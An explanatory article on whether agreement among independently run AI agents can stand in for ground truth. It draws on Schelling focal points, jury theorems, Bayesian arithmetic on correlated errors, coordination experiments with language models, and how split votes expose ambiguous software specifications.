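# Schelling points and majority voting as a substitute for ground truth when evaluating AI agents

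## What majority agreement is meant to replace

Majority voting among AI agents is a way to judge answers when the correct ones are not available. Several agents work separately on the same task. Whoever set the task then accepts the most common answer, or uses the level of agreement to decide how much to trust it. The practice borrows from game theory the idea that people who cannot communicate often choose the same option because it stands out to all of them. It also borrows from the mathematics of voting, which gives conditions under which a majority is right more often than its individual members.

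Suppose a company asks five agents to each write a billing program. A customer who paid $31 for January cancels on the 10th, and the program must refund the unused days. Four programs refund $21. The fifth counts the 10th as an unused day and refunds $22. The company has no list of correct refunds, so it cannot check which amount is right. The obvious choice is to accept the majority's answer of $21 and reject the fifth program.

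Commercial products already use something like this. According to a reply in the forum thread *What’s the point of multiple agents?*, Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, can run one prompt on several models in parallel so that the user can compare the results. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a feature that sends a query to three models at once, merges their answers and highlights where they agree. In Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity*, the company advertised the feature as a way to get a "higher-confidence answer". Whether agreement justifies that extra confidence depends on why the models agree.

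### Ground truth, and why it is often missing

Ground truth is the correct answer to a task, established independently of the agents being evaluated. For a refund, it might be the amount the company's accountant worked out by hand. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, call detecting errors without ground truth a fundamental challenge for safe deployment. They worry most about models that are wrong but certain, because the models' own confidence scores then give no warning.

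Ground truth is most often missing because labelling by hand takes too much work. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, ran a set of geography questions ten times and found it impractical to label all the answers by hand, so a language model labelled them instead. Perez still needed human labels for the first run to check the model's labels, and the two matched 85% of the time.

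Sometimes there is no ground truth because the task is new. Benchmarks for coding agents often remove a function from an existing project, have the agent write it again, and run the project's existing tests on the result. A company that needs a function nobody has written before has no such tests.

Coding agents can write missing tests, and they now do a good deal of this work. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that in real projects they were more likely than other contributors to change test files and to add mocks, which are stand-ins for real components and can hide whether the parts work together. But a test from the same source as the code is a poor substitute for ground truth. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes tests, then code, and then revises both until they agree. On 455 functions from eight Python projects, most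 of the programs that failed the projects' own tests had passed the agent's tests, because the agent's code and tests shared an incomplete understanding of the task.

Formal specifications, which state in logic what a program must do so that a verifier can check it, have a similar weakness. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined the specifications language models write when given incorrect code. The models wrote a well-formed specification consistent with the original requirement for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs. They more often wrote the code's mistake into the specification than wrote one that was merely too loose.

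### What the company is counting

The specification is the written task description that every agent receives. The intended answer is what the task's author wanted, and the specification can fail to convey it without anyone noticing. For example, "Refund the unused days" leaves open whether the day of cancellation counts as used.

A majority answer has more than half the votes, while a plurality answer has more votes than any other. The agreement rate is the share of agents that gave the most common answer. Four of the five votes went to $21, so it has a majority and the agreement rate is 80%. If the programs had refunded $21, $21, $22, $20 and $31, then $21 would have only a plurality, and the agreement rate would be 40%.

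Errors are independent when one agent's mistake on a question does not change the probability that another agent gets it wrong. Two agents that each get 10% of questions wrong will both be wrong on about 1% of questions if their errors are independent. If they always get the same questions wrong, both will be wrong on 10%, so the second agent adds nothing.

Agents that are kept apart can still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think that separation makes voters independent. Voters who never influence each other can still share evidence, concepts, methods and working conditions, and each of these can push them all the same way. Agents share a specification, and often much of their training data. The original jury theorem, the classic result in favour of large majorities, assumes that voters' errors are independent.

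### Focal points

Agents can converge even where the specification does not determine the answer. The economist Thomas Schelling described how people do this in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) told respondents to meet someone in New York City. They had not agreed on a place and could not communicate, and the other person had the same instructions. An absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When they were also asked to guess the hour, nearly all of them chose noon.

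A payoff table shows why this is odd. Lewis, in *Convention*, a philosophical study that builds on Schelling's work, draws one for two people and three meeting places. With New York names filled in, it looks like this, each cell giving your payoff and then the other person's:

| | They go to Grand Central | They go to Times Square | They go to the Empire State Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Grand Central | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
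| You go to Times Square | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| You go to the Empire State Building | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell on the diagonal is an equilibrium because neither person could have done better by going somewhere else alone. The three are equally good, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer any of them, and two people who choose at random meet one time in three. Schelling's respondents did much better because one place stood out, and each could expect it to stand out to the other. Such an option is called a focal point, or Schelling point. Myerson (2009) states more generally, in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, that anything in a game's setting or history that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, and so to play it.

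Which answer stands out depends on the people choosing. Many of the respondents were students at Yale in the 1950s. In an interview with Steelman (*Thomas Schelling*, 2005), Schelling recalled that most male students in New England attended men's colleges and most female students attended women's colleges. Couples met in New York, and the trains all ran to Grand Central. Later students almost never chose Grand Central, because their habits were different, though the city's map had changed little.

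A focal point also does not have to be a good option. Myerson gives a game in which two friendly players get 50 each and two aggressive players get 20 each, while anyone who is friendly to an aggressor gets nothing. Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both equilibria. Players who have learned to expect aggression will keep choosing it, though both would prefer mutual friendliness.

AI agents differ from Schelling's respondents in two ways. His respondents were trying to match each other, whereas an agent writing a billing program usually does not know that other agents exist. When agents do converge, it is because similar models interpret the same text the same way. Language models have also played Schelling's kind of game directly, and those experiments bear on what agents can converge on. The larger difference is in what counts as success. Schelling wrote of his puzzles that "any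 solution is 'correct' if enough people think so." A meeting place is right because both people go there, but a refund is right or wrong regardless of how many programs print it. The jury theorems likewise assume a correct answer that does not depend on the vote.

### Three reasons for the same answer

So four programs can print $21 for quite different reasons.

The four agents may have reached the correct answer by following a specification that made clear the company wanted the day of cancellation to count as used, and by calculating correctly.

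They may have read the specification the same natural way. It required only a refund of "the unused days", and most readers would count a day as used if the customer still had the service on it. But the company meant to refund that day too, so the intended answer was $22.

The agents may also agree because they share a habit or a gap. The specification stated plainly that the company refunds the day of cancellation, but four agents overlooked the sentence because most of the billing code they had learned from does the opposite.

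Agents may agree because they have found the truth, because they share a natural reading of the text, or because they share a habit. The votes look identical in all three cases, but agreement guarantees a correct refund only in the first. In the second, the refund is correct if the author meant the same thing, which depends on the author and the wording, and in the third it is correct only by luck.

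*NepPlural* (2026), a study of Nepali comments on migration, found that models agreed on wrong labels, partly because of their instructions and partly for other reasons. The models had to assign each comment a persona, such as "Pro-Migration". When the instructions forced a choice for every comment, the models agreed on personas for comments that had none. A quality check based on agreement between models would have accepted these labels. Where human annotators did see a persona, the models' labels were good, scoring 0.83 to 0.88 out of 1. When the models were allowed to abstain, their majority vote scored 0.85 against human labels, compared with 0.75 for a native speaker judged in the same way. Much of the shared error had therefore come from the instructions, but not all of it, since all three models still labelled a question about savings abroad as Pro-Migration.

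A language model can also repeat the same mistake across different kinds of task. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes a programming task for which a model wrote a program and, separately, a condition that any correct output should satisfy. The condition followed the same reasoning as the program and contained the same error, so the incorrect program passed the check.

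A very high agreement rate does not show why the labellers agree. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of small decision models, one language model produced the labelled test cases and a second relabelled them. The second model agreed with the stored labels on 94% to 99% of the cases, depending on the set. The paper presents this as evidence that the two models are consistent with each other and does not claim that the labels are correct.

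### How much agreement is worth

Agreement among agents is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that they are more likely to agree when it is right than when it is wrong. If they are unanimous just as often when they are wrong, the company can't use unanimity to judge whether an answer is right.

Some numbers help. Say that the most common answer among the five agents is right on 70% of questions of a certain kind. This is the prior, the confidence the company should have before it looks at how the votes fell. Say also that the agents are unanimous in 60% of the cases where that answer is right, and in 20% of the cases where it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the confidence after a unanimous vote:

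(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.42 / 0.48 = 0.875

In a thousand questions, 700 have a right answer in the lead and 420 of those are unanimous. Another 300 have a wrong answer in the lead and 60 of those are unanimous. Out of 480 unanimous votes, 420 are right. Now let the agents share more of their mistakes, and leave everything else alone:

| Wrong cases that are unanimous | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Confidence after unanimity |
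|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 420 | 15 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 420 | 60 | 0.875 |
| 50% | 420 | 150 | 0.74 |
| 60% | 420 | 180 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 420 | 240 | 0.64 |

At 50%, unanimity raises confidence from 0.70 to 0.74, which is hardly worth running four extra agents. At 60%, it leaves confidence unchanged. Above 60%, it should make the company less confident. This would happen if the agents made the same mistakes on hard questions and disagreed over details on easy ones.

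By the same rule, a split vote lowers confidence in the leading answer. In the 20% case, the vote splits on 520 of the thousand questions, and the leading answer is right on 280 of those, so confidence drops to 0.54. Gorbett and Jana also use disagreement as a warning, taking a second model's surprise on reading an answer as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

The company cannot tell from the votes alone how often the agents are unanimous in wrong cases. It sees that they were unanimous on 480 of 1,000 questions, but it would see the same total if they were unanimous in 48% of right cases and 48% of wrong ones. In that case, a unanimous vote should leave its confidence at 0.70. To find out whether this is happening, the company needs some questions with known answers.

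Even a rare shared failure can make unanimous agreement much weaker evidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modelled witnesses at a police line-up. A witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13% of the time if not. In 1% of line-ups, the procedure is faulty and witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. On these figures, starting from even odds, unanimous agreement never raises the probability of guilt to 95%, however many witnesses there are. The probability peaks at about 94% with three witnesses and falls to about 59% with ten. Ten witnesses with such poor memories would hardly ever all agree in a sound line-up, so their agreement suggests that the procedure was faulty.

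The fall would be much gentler for agents that are nearly always right, because they would often agree on the correct answer. The ceiling would remain, however, because if a flaw in the specification leads every agent to the same wrong answer on 2% of questions, extra agents will repeat that answer and the error won't show up in the votes.

Anyone relying on such a vote should therefore first check that the question has an answer the agents can converge on, then write the specification, keep the agents independent, and choose the number of votes and the counting rule. They should then measure how far the agents' errors overlap and whether their agreement predicts correctness on questions with known answers. Three examples then show how far a majority can stand in for the right answer: a trial with 48 programs, a scheme in which programs vote on tests, and agents that earn rewards for agreeing.

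## Check that the question has an answer the agents can converge on

Five agents will produce a most common answer to almost any question, even one that has no right answer. Before counting votes, the company should therefore ask what, if anything, would make an answer right. That could be a fact, the wording of the specification or a convention that other people follow.

### What would make an answer right

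Some questions have factual answers that the agents can work out. For example, January has 21 days left after the 10th, whatever the company intended. If the agents agree on 21, their agreement is evidence that 21 is correct.

The question of whether the day of cancellation counts as used is different, because the agents can learn what the company decided only from the specification. Their agreement shows that the wording leads them to the same reading, which may not be the one the company intended.

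Other questions are matters of convention. Suppose the billing programs exchange refund records, and nobody has fixed how to write the date. Neither 2026-01-10 nor 10/01/2026 is more correct, and the programs only need to use the same format. Agreement then comes close to making an answer right, as long as it includes everyone who has to use the result. If the accounts department's software expects the day first, putting the year first is wrong even if five agents agree on it.

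Some questions have no right answer. If the company asks for a colour for the refund button and four agents choose blue, the company learns only which colour such models tend to choose.

A task usually contains several questions. For example, a refund program has to do arithmetic, apply the cancellation rule and choose a format for the amount. If one program prints "$21" and another prints "21.00 USD", a vote on the raw output counts them as disagreeing, even though they reached the same amount. It is better to vote on each question separately and skip those without a right answer.

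### How people converge without a fact to guide them

A matching game like Schelling's has one equilibrium for each of its *n* options. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini et al., 2026) proves that players who ignore the options' names can only choose at random, so two players match one time in *n*. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) gives the example of two players who each name a number from 1 to 100. Random choices would match one time in a hundred, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100.

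Names help because some of them stand out, which economists call salience. Ballestero and colleagues describe three ways to use it, taken from *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994). With primary salience, a player gives the first answer that comes to mind. With secondary salience, the player gives the answer they expect to come to the other player's mind. With Schelling salience, the player looks for an option that is unique in some way both can recognise, even if neither would think of it first. A person asked for any positive number might think of 7 but choose 1 when trying to match someone, because 1 is the smallest positive whole number.

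Mehta and colleagues tested this by running games like Schelling's under controlled conditions. Some people just picked an answer, while others earned money for matching a partner. The paid players matched more often, so they were doing more than naming whatever came to mind.

The measure in these experiments is the coordination index, the chance that two players drawn at random gave the same answer. If *n* players take part and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, it is

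CI = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

For five players who split 3 to 2, that gives (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 8/20 = 0.4. The agreement rate for the same vote is 60%. (Ballestero and colleagues use the name "agreement rate" for the coordination index.) The two measures behave differently:

| How five votes split | Agreement rate | Coordination index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 80% | 0.6 |
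| 3–2 | 60% | 0.4 |
| 3–1–1 | 60% | 0.3 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 40% | 0.1 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 20% | 0 |

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) used experiments of this kind to test two theories of how people match their choices. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, players choose based on shared beliefs about which option others lean towards before thinking about it. According to team reasoning, players ask which choice would work best for the pair if both reasoned the same way. Given the list Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario, someone predicting another person's first thought might well choose Florida, while someone looking for a rule that both could find might choose Ontario, the only place outside the United States.

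People in Amsterdam and Nottingham answered such questions under three instructions. Under "pick", they chose any option they liked. Under "guess", they tried to name the option that a partner would choose. Under "coordinate", they tried to choose the same option as a partner who was also trying to match them. Aharon and colleagues report the average coordination index multiplied by the number of options, so that random choice scores 1 however long the list is. In Amsterdam, people scored 1.12 under "pick", 1.27 under "guess" and 1.85 under "coordinate". The large rise from "guess" to "coordinate" fits team reasoning, since people who were trying to match did much better than people who were only predicting their partner's choice. In Nottingham the scores were 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18, so most of the gain came with "guess", which fits cognitive hierarchy theory. Bardsley and colleagues found strong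 support for team reasoning in one of their two experiments and support for cognitive hierarchy theory in the other. People evidently have more than one way of finding a focal point, which makes it hard to predict from the list alone which option they will choose.

### When the truth stands out most

For a question of fact, the right answer can be the focal point. Agents that calculate a refund correctly all arrive at $21 without trying to match each other. For the right answer to become the focal point, each agent must have a fair chance of finding it, and the agents that get it wrong must make different mistakes.

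Suppose each agent gets the correct refund, $21, only 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time: $22 (counting the 10th as unused), $20 (dropping a day), $21.70 (dividing by 30 days), $10 (refunding the used days), $31 (refunding everything) and $0. If their errors are independent, two agents will both answer $21 in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases and share a wrong answer in 6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 6% of cases. When two agents match, they are therefore right 16 times out of 22, or 73% of the time, compared with 40% for one agent alone.

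Now suppose that every agent that errs answers $22. The agents are as accurate as before, but they share the wrong answer in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases. They now match in 52% of cases instead of 22%, but only 31% of those matches are right. A misleading example in the specification could make the wrong answer the focal point in this way.

A search-and-rescue experiment by Aharon and colleagues shows the same dependence with real outcomes. They gave a language model maps of the terrain around the starting points of 65 searches for missing hikers and asked where each hiker would be found. They then tried four prompts that directed the model towards places likely to attract a lost person, such as trail junctions and shorelines. Over all 65 cases, the best of these prompts reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where rescuers had found the hiker near a salient feature, as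 judged by GPT-5.5, it reduced the error from 2,580 metres to 2,410. These figures imply that the prompt made predictions about 190 metres worse on average in the other 29 cases, where the hiker was not found near a salient feature. GPT-5.5 could sort the cases only because it was given the locations where the hikers were found, which a search team would not have.

### What stands out to language models

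Aharon and colleagues also put the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, 14 from each city, to more than 20 language models. Under "guess" and "coordinate", they told each model that its partner was another language model. They ran each question 30 times in each of three random orders of the options, which makes 90 runs per question. The table gives the normalised index for people and for two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, with the answers pooled within each family:

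| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models' lead over people is largest under "pick", where nobody is trying to match, and it shrinks once people try to. People who are free to choose follow their own tastes, so their answers vary much more than the models' do.

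Models do worse relative to people when model families are mixed. When the researchers pooled seven models from the Llama, Qwen and OpenAI GPT-oss families, they stayed competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people were clearly ahead in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate". The paper also says people were ahead of single families in Nottingham, but the scores in the table support this only for Qwen under "coordinate".

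Models and people favored different answers to some questions. One list offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. Under "coordinate", people overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33 out of 5, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. From a list of four American states and Ontario, people chose Florida by a large margin, while the models mostly chose whichever place came first. When the researchers advised the models to choose the option least like the others, they switched to Ontario and scored 2.86 under "coordinate", against 2.88 for people. Someone who saw only the index would conclude that the models now did as well as people, and would miss that they had converged on a different place.

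This matters for conventions that people also have to follow. Aharon and colleagues combined people's choices with those of GPT-oss-120B and found that, in the "coordinate" condition, the normalised index was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham than for people alone. A panel of models can be nearly unanimous about a date format or a label that its human users would not expect.

The habit of choosing the first option can also distort a vote. In the experiment, it scattered the answers because the order of the options changed between runs. If every agent on a panel receives the options in the same order, the habit will push them towards the same answer, whatever it is. Shuffling the options separately for each agent can prevent this.

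GPT-oss-120B showed no clear improvement at its medium and high reasoning settings compared with low, and it sometimes did worse. It often wrote a longer, more elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. On a list of years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number, which few people would notice, while people asked to guess mostly chose 2000.

Changing the prompt had a larger effect. When the researchers told the models that they and their partners came from Nottingham or Amsterdam, and should choose as people from there would, the pooled models matched or surpassed people. On a question about times of the week, the models had been split between two answers, and this prompt moved nearly all of them to Saturday night. It did not help with the list of places. A sentence of context can change which option stands out, but whoever writes it has to know what context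 the models lack.

### Alike by default, or alike on purpose

Agents on an ordinary panel are not trying to match each other, so the company needs to know how similar their answers are by default. Ballestero and colleagues designed an experiment to separate this default similarity ("primary algorithmic monoculture") from changes that agents make in response to a reward ("strategic algorithmic monoculture").

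They put 12 open questions, such as "name any city in the world", to 301 people and 16 language models. One group of people simply gave an answer. A second group could earn a dollar by matching a randomly chosen partner, and a third could earn a dollar by differing from one. The models received equivalent instructions without money. Each model answered each question 50 times under each of the three instructions, for a total of 28,800 responses. Open questions have no first option to fall back on, so position could not produce the agreement. These are the average chances that two answers matched:

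| | Two people | Two runs of the same model | Two models, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answering | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Rewarded for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Rewarded for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Much of the models' agreement existed before they had any reason to agree. Two models gave the same answer 36% of the time when they were simply answering the question, more often than people did when trying to match. Rewarding the models for matching raised this by 16 points, and their written reasoning referred much more often to what the other player would choose.

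The models also had trouble avoiding a match. Two runs of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time when a match meant losing the reward. They had enough other answers to match less often, since two runs matched only 12% of the time when the researchers had each model list up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random.

Individual models varied widely. Google's Gemma 3 27B matched itself about 92% of the time whatever the instruction. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate fell from 89% when just answering to 79% when rewarded for matching, while one DeepSeek model's rate doubled from 37% to 74%.

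The reward also changed which answers the models converged on. Asked for a positive number, they most often answered 7 or 42 without the reward, but chose 1 in 79% of cases when rewarded for matching. The models and the people often had different favourites. When matching was rewarded, 98% of the models' answers to the question about car makers were Toyota, while people's most common answer was Ford, at 47%. People's most common month was November, presumably because they took the survey on 24 November.

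A panel of five agents has ten pairs. At the 36% rate, five different models that are just answering would produce 3.6 matching pairs on average. A 3–1–1 split has three matching pairs and a 3–2 split has four, so five different models that split 3–2 agree about as much as they would on a question with no right answer. Five runs of one model would produce 5.8 matching pairs on average, close to the six in a 4–1 split. These averages come from 12 very open questions. A question with only two plausible answers would produce more agreement by chance.

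The informal forum experiment *Can LLMs Coordinate?* shows why the default needs measuring. It gave 75 short prompts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and told each model that it would earn a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. All five chose 7 as a number between 1 and 10, and all five answered "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Four chose Springfield as a minor American town. They did not all agree on an island or a moon, and when asked for an AI model, Grok named itself. The prompt "A rich man" got five different replies, including "nothing" and "A poor man".

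GPT-5 scored best, matching 1.84 of the other four models on average, and Gemini scored worst with 1.64. Over all the models and prompts, the scores correspond to a coordination index of 0.43. One commenter argued that the models shared a bias and were not reasoning about each other. The author replied by quoting reasoning in which Claude looked for a "schelling point", but conceded that it would be interesting to see how the models answered if they weren't told about the scoring. Ballestero and colleagues ran that comparison on their own questions, and their results suggest that the commenter and the author were both partly right.

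### Measure the panel's own baseline

To make the same comparison for its billing agents, the company can write roughly twenty questions that look like the real ones but have no right answer, put them to the same agents, and use their level of agreement as the baseline.

A question about goodwill credits, for which the specification has no rule, might read: "A customer who paid $31 for January cancels on the 10th. We want to offer a goodwill credit. How much should it be?" If four agents still answer $21, they can converge on that amount from the figures in the question alone. Four votes for $21 on the real refund question would then be weak evidence that the agents had read and applied the refund rule.

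The baseline questions should have the same answer format as the real ones and about as many plausible answers. The agents should run with the same settings and should not be told to match answers. Small differences in wording also matter. When Ballestero and colleagues added an instruction to think thoroughly to prompts that only asked for an answer, the rate at which a model matched itself fell from 57% to 45%.

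Twenty questions and five agents give 200 pairs of answers. Suppose 90 pairs match on the baseline questions, a coordination index of 0.45, and 170 match on twenty real refund questions, an index of 0.85. The agents are then responding to something in the refund questions that the baseline questions lack. If only 100 pairs matched on the refund questions, an index of 0.50, there would be little evidence of that. The baseline applies only to the models it was measured on. Nearly all the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may favour different answers, so the company should measure the baseline again when it replaces an agent.

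Agreement well above the baseline does not prove that the answers are right. The agents might all misread the refund rule in the same way, and the goodwill questions would not reveal this because they contain no refund rule. Questions built from random strings, which give agents even fewer cues to converge on, have the same limit. The baseline is most useful when agreement on the real questions does not exceed it. Then either the agents can't work out the answer or the specification gives them too little information, and the company should check the wording before it pays for more votes.

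## Write the specification the agents will converge on

Agents that work separately can still agree because they have all read the same specification, and its most natural reading acts as a focal point. Whoever sets the task controls the specification, so it's worth getting right before counting votes.

### Why the text can serve as a focal point

Suppose a customer gives five agents this specification for a function: "Return the date one month later." Given 10 February 2026, all five programs return 10 March.

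The agents could have got the date wrong in many ways. A program that added 30 days would return 12 March, and one that miscounted by a day would return 9 or 11 March. As with the refund amounts, such varied mistakes rarely match, so the five agents probably agreed because they all found the natural meaning of the words. The scheme in which programs vote on tests relies on the same argument.

The specification has no rule for an input of 31 January, since there is no 31 February. Four programs return 28 February, the last day of the next month. The fifth carries the three extra days over and returns 3 March.

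The vote is four to one for 28 February, which is the common convention. But the right date depends on what the customer will use it for. A subscription company would probably want 28 February, so that every month contains one payment, while a company that lends equipment might want 3 March, so that a loan made on 31 January lasts 31 days. We can't tell from the votes which kind of company wrote the sentence.

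### Familiar code is a second focal point

Contrary to the argument's assumption, the agents have more in common than the text. Language models have learned from much of the same public code, so they can converge on a well-known solution whatever the wording. When a program adds one month to 31 January, Java's standard date library returns the last day of February, while JavaScript's date object rolls over into March. Five agents writing JavaScript might therefore reverse the vote for the same customer and the same sentence.

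A familiar solution can apparently win a majority vote even when the specification contradicts it. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that asked for a program to delete "repeating" connections in a network. This could mean deleting every copy of a connection that occurs more than once, or keeping the first copy and deleting the others. An example in the specification showed that the first meaning was correct. The researchers had the model DeepSeek-V3 write 20 programs, and all 20 kept the first copy and failed the example. Programmers who remove duplicates usually keep one copy, which may be why the example had no effect. After the researchers added "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", the model wrote a correct program every time.

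The customer can check whether agents are following the text or a habit by adding an unusual rule to the specification, such as "If the next month has no such day, return the first day of the month after it." The right answer for 31 January is then 1 March, which neither convention gives. Agents that switch to 1 March are following the text. If some still return 28 February out of habit, their agreement on other inputs is weaker evidence about what the text means.

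### Use split votes to find unclear wording

The lone vote for 3 March is useful even though it lost, because it shows where the specification has a gap. The customer can look for such gaps deliberately:

1. Have the agents write several programs from the same text, without contact.
2. Generate inputs, including unusual ones.
3. Run every program on every input and record the outputs.
4. Group the programs whose outputs match on all the inputs.
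5. Where two groups differ, check whether the text settles which output is right.
6. If it does, some of the programs have a bug. If it does not, ask the author, add the answer to the text and start again with new programs.

Automating the first four steps takes little compute. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) describes a tool that carries them out and returns a program from the largest group if that group holds a large enough share of the programs, and otherwise returns nothing. With 5 programs and 100 inputs, it needs 105 calls to a language model and 500 short program runs.

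The choice of inputs decides what a comparison can reveal. Here are four rules that a program might follow for "one month later", with the dates they give in 2026:

| Input | Same day, or the last day if there is none | Roll missing days over | Keep month-ends at month-end | Add 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | 10 March | 10 March | 10 March | 10 March |
| 31 January | 28 February | 3 March | 28 February | 28 February |
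| 10 March | 10 April | 10 April | 10 April | 7 April |
| 30 April | 30 May | 30 May | 31 May | 28 May |

All four rules give 10 March for 10 February, so the unanimous vote for 10 March could not distinguish between them. Even the plainly wrong rule of adding 28 days matches the majority on the first two inputs. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) describes a common way to get more varied inputs. A language model suggests typical and extreme cases from the task description, and a program then alters them, for example by changing a number's sign or a list's length.

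For the last step, the customer may find it easier to answer a question about behaviour than to label examples. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) presents Socrates, a system that asks users to choose from a list of possible behaviours. Users answered these questions more accurately than they labelled single inputs, and the resulting programs were correct more often. The question for the customer might be, "If the next month has no such day, should the function return the last day of that month, roll over into the following month, or report an error?" The third option is worth offering even though no agent chose it.

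Experienced programmers produce such splits too. The Ethereum blockchain runs on several programs, called clients, which separate teams write from common standards. In February 2025 two clients, Geth and Nethermind, gave different results for a cryptographic check on a list of pairs of points. The standard contained the note "If any input is the infinity point, pairing result will be 1." This could mean that the program should ignore that pair and check the rest, or that it should return 1 for the whole list. According to *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025), Geth at first seemed to have departed from the standard. The developers then found that the note was misleading, and later confirmed that its author had meant the first reading. Nethermind, the only client affected, changed its code within about an hour, and the note was removed from the standard. A vote among the clients would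 have picked the right reading, but it would have left the misleading note in the standard.

### How well splits reveal ambiguity

Disagreement does rise when a specification is ambiguous. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, rewrote 1,304 programming tasks to make each ambiguous in four different ways. They then measured how often two programs for the same task gave different test results, which is one minus the coordination index. These are the rates for the 164 tasks taken from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems:

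| Programs compared | Clear text | Ambiguous text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with itself | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-4 with itself | 14% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 with itself | 17% | 21% |
| Programs pooled from five models | 31% | 36% |

Ambiguity doubled the rate for GPT-4 and more than doubled it for DeepSeek-V3. It added only about six points to the rate for the pooled programs, which was already high. Different models make different mistakes, and the pool included CodeLlama, which got only a third of the clear tasks right. Disagreement between models of such uneven quality is therefore weak evidence that the wording is ambiguous. Comparing several programs from one capable model may detect ambiguity better, although those programs are also more likely to share a misreading.

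Asking the models directly whether each text was ambiguous worked badly. Only about half of the texts they flagged were ambiguous. Claude 3.5 caught nearly all the ambiguous texts, but it flagged the clear ones almost as often. The models in this study date from January 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be better judges.

Jia and colleagues built SpecFix, which uses disagreement between programs to repair specifications automatically. It has a model write 20 programs, groups them by behaviour, and picks the largest group that passes the examples in the specification. If no group passes, SpecFix corrects a program until that program passes. A model then makes the smallest change to the specification that would lead to the chosen behaviour and rule out the others. SpecFix keeps the change only if new programs agree more often and pass more of the examples.

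In tests with three models on two sets of Python problems, SpecFix changed 24% of the specifications. Among those, the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose by about a third on average. With DeepSeek-V3 on HumanEval, for example, it rose from 46% to 67%. Across all the problems, including the unchanged ones, the pass rate rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model and the set. Simply asking each model to find and fix ambiguities lowered the pass rate in all six combinations of model and problem set.

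Most of SpecFix's gain came from the examples, which are a small piece of ground truth. With GPT-4o on HumanEval, success rose by 0.9% when SpecFix only tried to make the programs agree, by 4.2% when it only tried to satisfy the examples, and by 6.8% when it did both.

For the date function, which comes with no examples, SpecFix would favour the largest group and write "use the last day of the next month" into the text without anyone having asked the customer. All five votes in the next round would then go to 28 February.

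### Ambiguities that every program resolves alike

Splits can reveal an ambiguity only if at least one program takes a different reading. For example, a customer might want the last day of one month to lead to the last day of the next, so that 30 April leads to 31 May. If none of the five agents thinks of this rule, all five programs will return 30 May. The customer will see the split over 31 January, answer that the function should use the last day of February, and receive five programs that agree on every input but are all wrong for 30 April.

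Richter and Papadakis call this "detrimental semantic collapse", meaning that all the programs a model writes behave in the same wrong way. In one of their examples, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models' programs consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the task's tests accept only the largest whole number.

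They measured how often this happens with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, using ten programs per task from each model. With the original task descriptions, all ten programs agreed on a wrong behaviour in about 3% of HumanEval tasks. The figure was 10% to 16% for MBPP, a set of beginners' Python problems, and 18% to 32% for LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. Competition problems are hard, so many of those cases are probably shared mistakes rather than misreadings. But on versions of MBPP that were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the figure rose to between 23% and 55%.

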